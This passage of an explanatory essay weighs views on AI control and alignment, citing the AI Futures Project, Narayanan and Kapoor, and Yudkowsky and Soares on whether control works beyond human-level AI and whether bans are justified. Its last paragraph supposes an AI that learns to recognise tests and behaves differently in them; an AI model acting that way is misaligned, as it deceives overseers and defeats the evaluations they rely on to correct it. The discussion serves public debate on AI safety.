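No one can run such a test for a machine far above human level. The AI Futures Project agrees that control is valuable while AI is close to that level, partly because it buys time to find better methods, but doubts that control would work beyond it. It cites a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, in which a good password is enough against every security threat except Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency, against which nothing is enough. The AI Futures Project concludes that it is better not to have an adversary that capable in the first place.

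On the extreme definition, the most urgent task is to make sure that an AI has acceptable goals, which researchers call alignment, before it becomes too capable to correct. If they can't do this reliably, the alternative is not to build the machine. That would probably require agreements between governments, since one company's restraint does little if a rival carries on. Limiting how far AI may develop its own successors without human involvement would also be important, because a large gap in capability could open this way before anyone outside the company building it noticed.

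Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures like these would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology. For example, a ban that only a few large companies or governments could get round would leave them with even more power over everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that we can repeal an unnecessary law but can't recover from extinction. How persuasive that is depends on how likely a very large gap is. If likelihood didn't matter, the same reasoning would justify banning almost anything that someone could imagine ending the world.

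Precautions against a slightly smarter machine are worth taking on either view, but someone has to decide when they are no longer enough. An AI that passes every test may be safe, or it may have learned to recognise tests and behave differently in them. While the gap in intelligence between people and the AI is small, people have some chance of telling which is true by examining how the AI works and comparing its behaviour inside and outside tests. If the gap becomes very large, they may have almost no chance.
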